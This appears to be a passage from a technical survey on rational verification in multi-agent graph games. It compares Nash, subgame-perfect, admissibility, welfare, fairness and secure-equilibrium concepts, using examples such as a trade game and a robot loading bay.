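Even a spectator has to choose a solution concept, which then applies to every agent in the system. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* includes a three-state game in which this choice matters. Two firms, agents 1 and 2, could trade. In state a they are not trading, and agent 1 can wait or start trade by moving to b. In b, agent 2 can continue trade or end it permanently by moving to c. Each agent earns 1 for every tick spent in b and 0 otherwise,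 and wants the highest long-run average payoff.

Let φ = F b, which means that trade starts at some point. Suppose agent 1 plans to wait forever and agent 2 plans to end trade as soon as it starts. Agent 1 gains nothing by starting trade, and agent 2 gains nothing by changing its plan, because agent 1 would still be waiting. These plans form a Nash equilibrium in which φ is false, so the answer to A-Nash for φ is "no".

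However, agent 2's threat is not credible, because if agent 1 did start trade, agent 2 would earn an average of 0 by ending it and 1 by continuing. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that the strategies also form an equilibrium after agent 1 has moved to b. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, agent 2 would therefore continue trade, and agent 1 starts it because it expects this. This makes φ true in all of them, so the answer is now "yes".

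The graph, the payoffs and φ are the same in both checks. If we also call an agent correct when it acts rationally, the choice of solution concept determines who is at fault. Agent 2's plan is correct under Nash equilibrium but incorrect under subgame-perfect equilibrium. The verifier can therefore assign fault by choosing the solution concept, much as a privileged specifier could by choosing φ, but neither firm has consented to this.

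A stricter equilibrium concept does not always give a more useful answer. In the file-sharing game, every run that the strategies can produce is a Nash equilibrium run because each agent can threaten to stop uploading. The threat is credible because once both agents only download, neither can gain by uploading. Every such run is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium run.

Researchers may also choose a concept because it is easier to compute. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin regard subgame-perfect equilibrium as the better model of rational behaviour in games on graphs, but they studied Nash equilibrium first because it is easier to handle. If players want to reach their targets as fast as possible, checking a system is coNP-complete against Nash responses and PSPACE-complete against subgame-perfect responses.

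Under iterated admissibility, one of the alternatives covered in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, each agent discards any strategy that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. The agents then repeat this step with the strategies that remain, and they do not have to settle on an equilibrium. In the trade example, agent 2 discards every plan to end trade. Agent 1 then discards the plan to wait forever, so trade starts, as it does in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

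Some tools select among equilibria instead. Parker describes methods for games with chance that look for the Nash equilibrium with the highest social welfare, which is the sum of the agents' payoffs. Another criterion, social fairness, minimises the difference between those payoffs. Suppose two robots can reach their destinations with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 in one equilibrium, and 0.5 each in another. A tool that maximises social welfare would select the first, and one that uses social fairness would select the second, so whoever chooses the criterion affects each robot's chance of reaching its destination.

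Parker also describes correlated equilibria, in which the agents base their actions on a shared random signal. In the loading bay, a public coin toss could decide which robot enters first. Both robots have the same chance of going first, and each does best to follow the result if the other does, but the owners still have to accept a coin toss as the way to decide.

In his 2025 thesis, Brice varied how agents judge risk. Given a choice between 2 for certain and a fair coin toss for 0 or 3, an agent that maximises its expected payoff takes the 2, because the toss is worth 1.5 on average. An extreme pessimist, who considers only the worst possible result, also takes the 2, but an extreme optimist, who considers only the best, tosses the coin. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in given ranges is undecidable when agents maximise expected payoffs. Brice proved that the problem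 becomes NP-complete if all the agents are extreme pessimists, and P-complete if they are all extreme optimists. These assumptions make the problem decidable, but few owners would want an agent that considers only the best possible result.

Brice also studied strong secure equilibria, in which no group of agents can harm an outsider without harming one of its own members. He proposes them for exchanges between agents that have no trusted third party. In his example, three agents keep exchanging items and take turns as the intermediary for the other two. If the intermediary helps one agent cheat the other, the victim stops trading with both. The intermediary loses a trading partner and gains nothing, so it has no reason to help.

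With this concept, a verifier can assume in the same check that some agents are hostile, some selfish and some trustworthy. The verifier gives a hostile agent, which might do anything, a goal that is always true, so no punishment can deter it. A trusted agent gets a goal that becomes false whenever another agent's goal does, so it never takes part in an attack. Some of the goals in the check therefore come from the verifier instead of the agents' owners.
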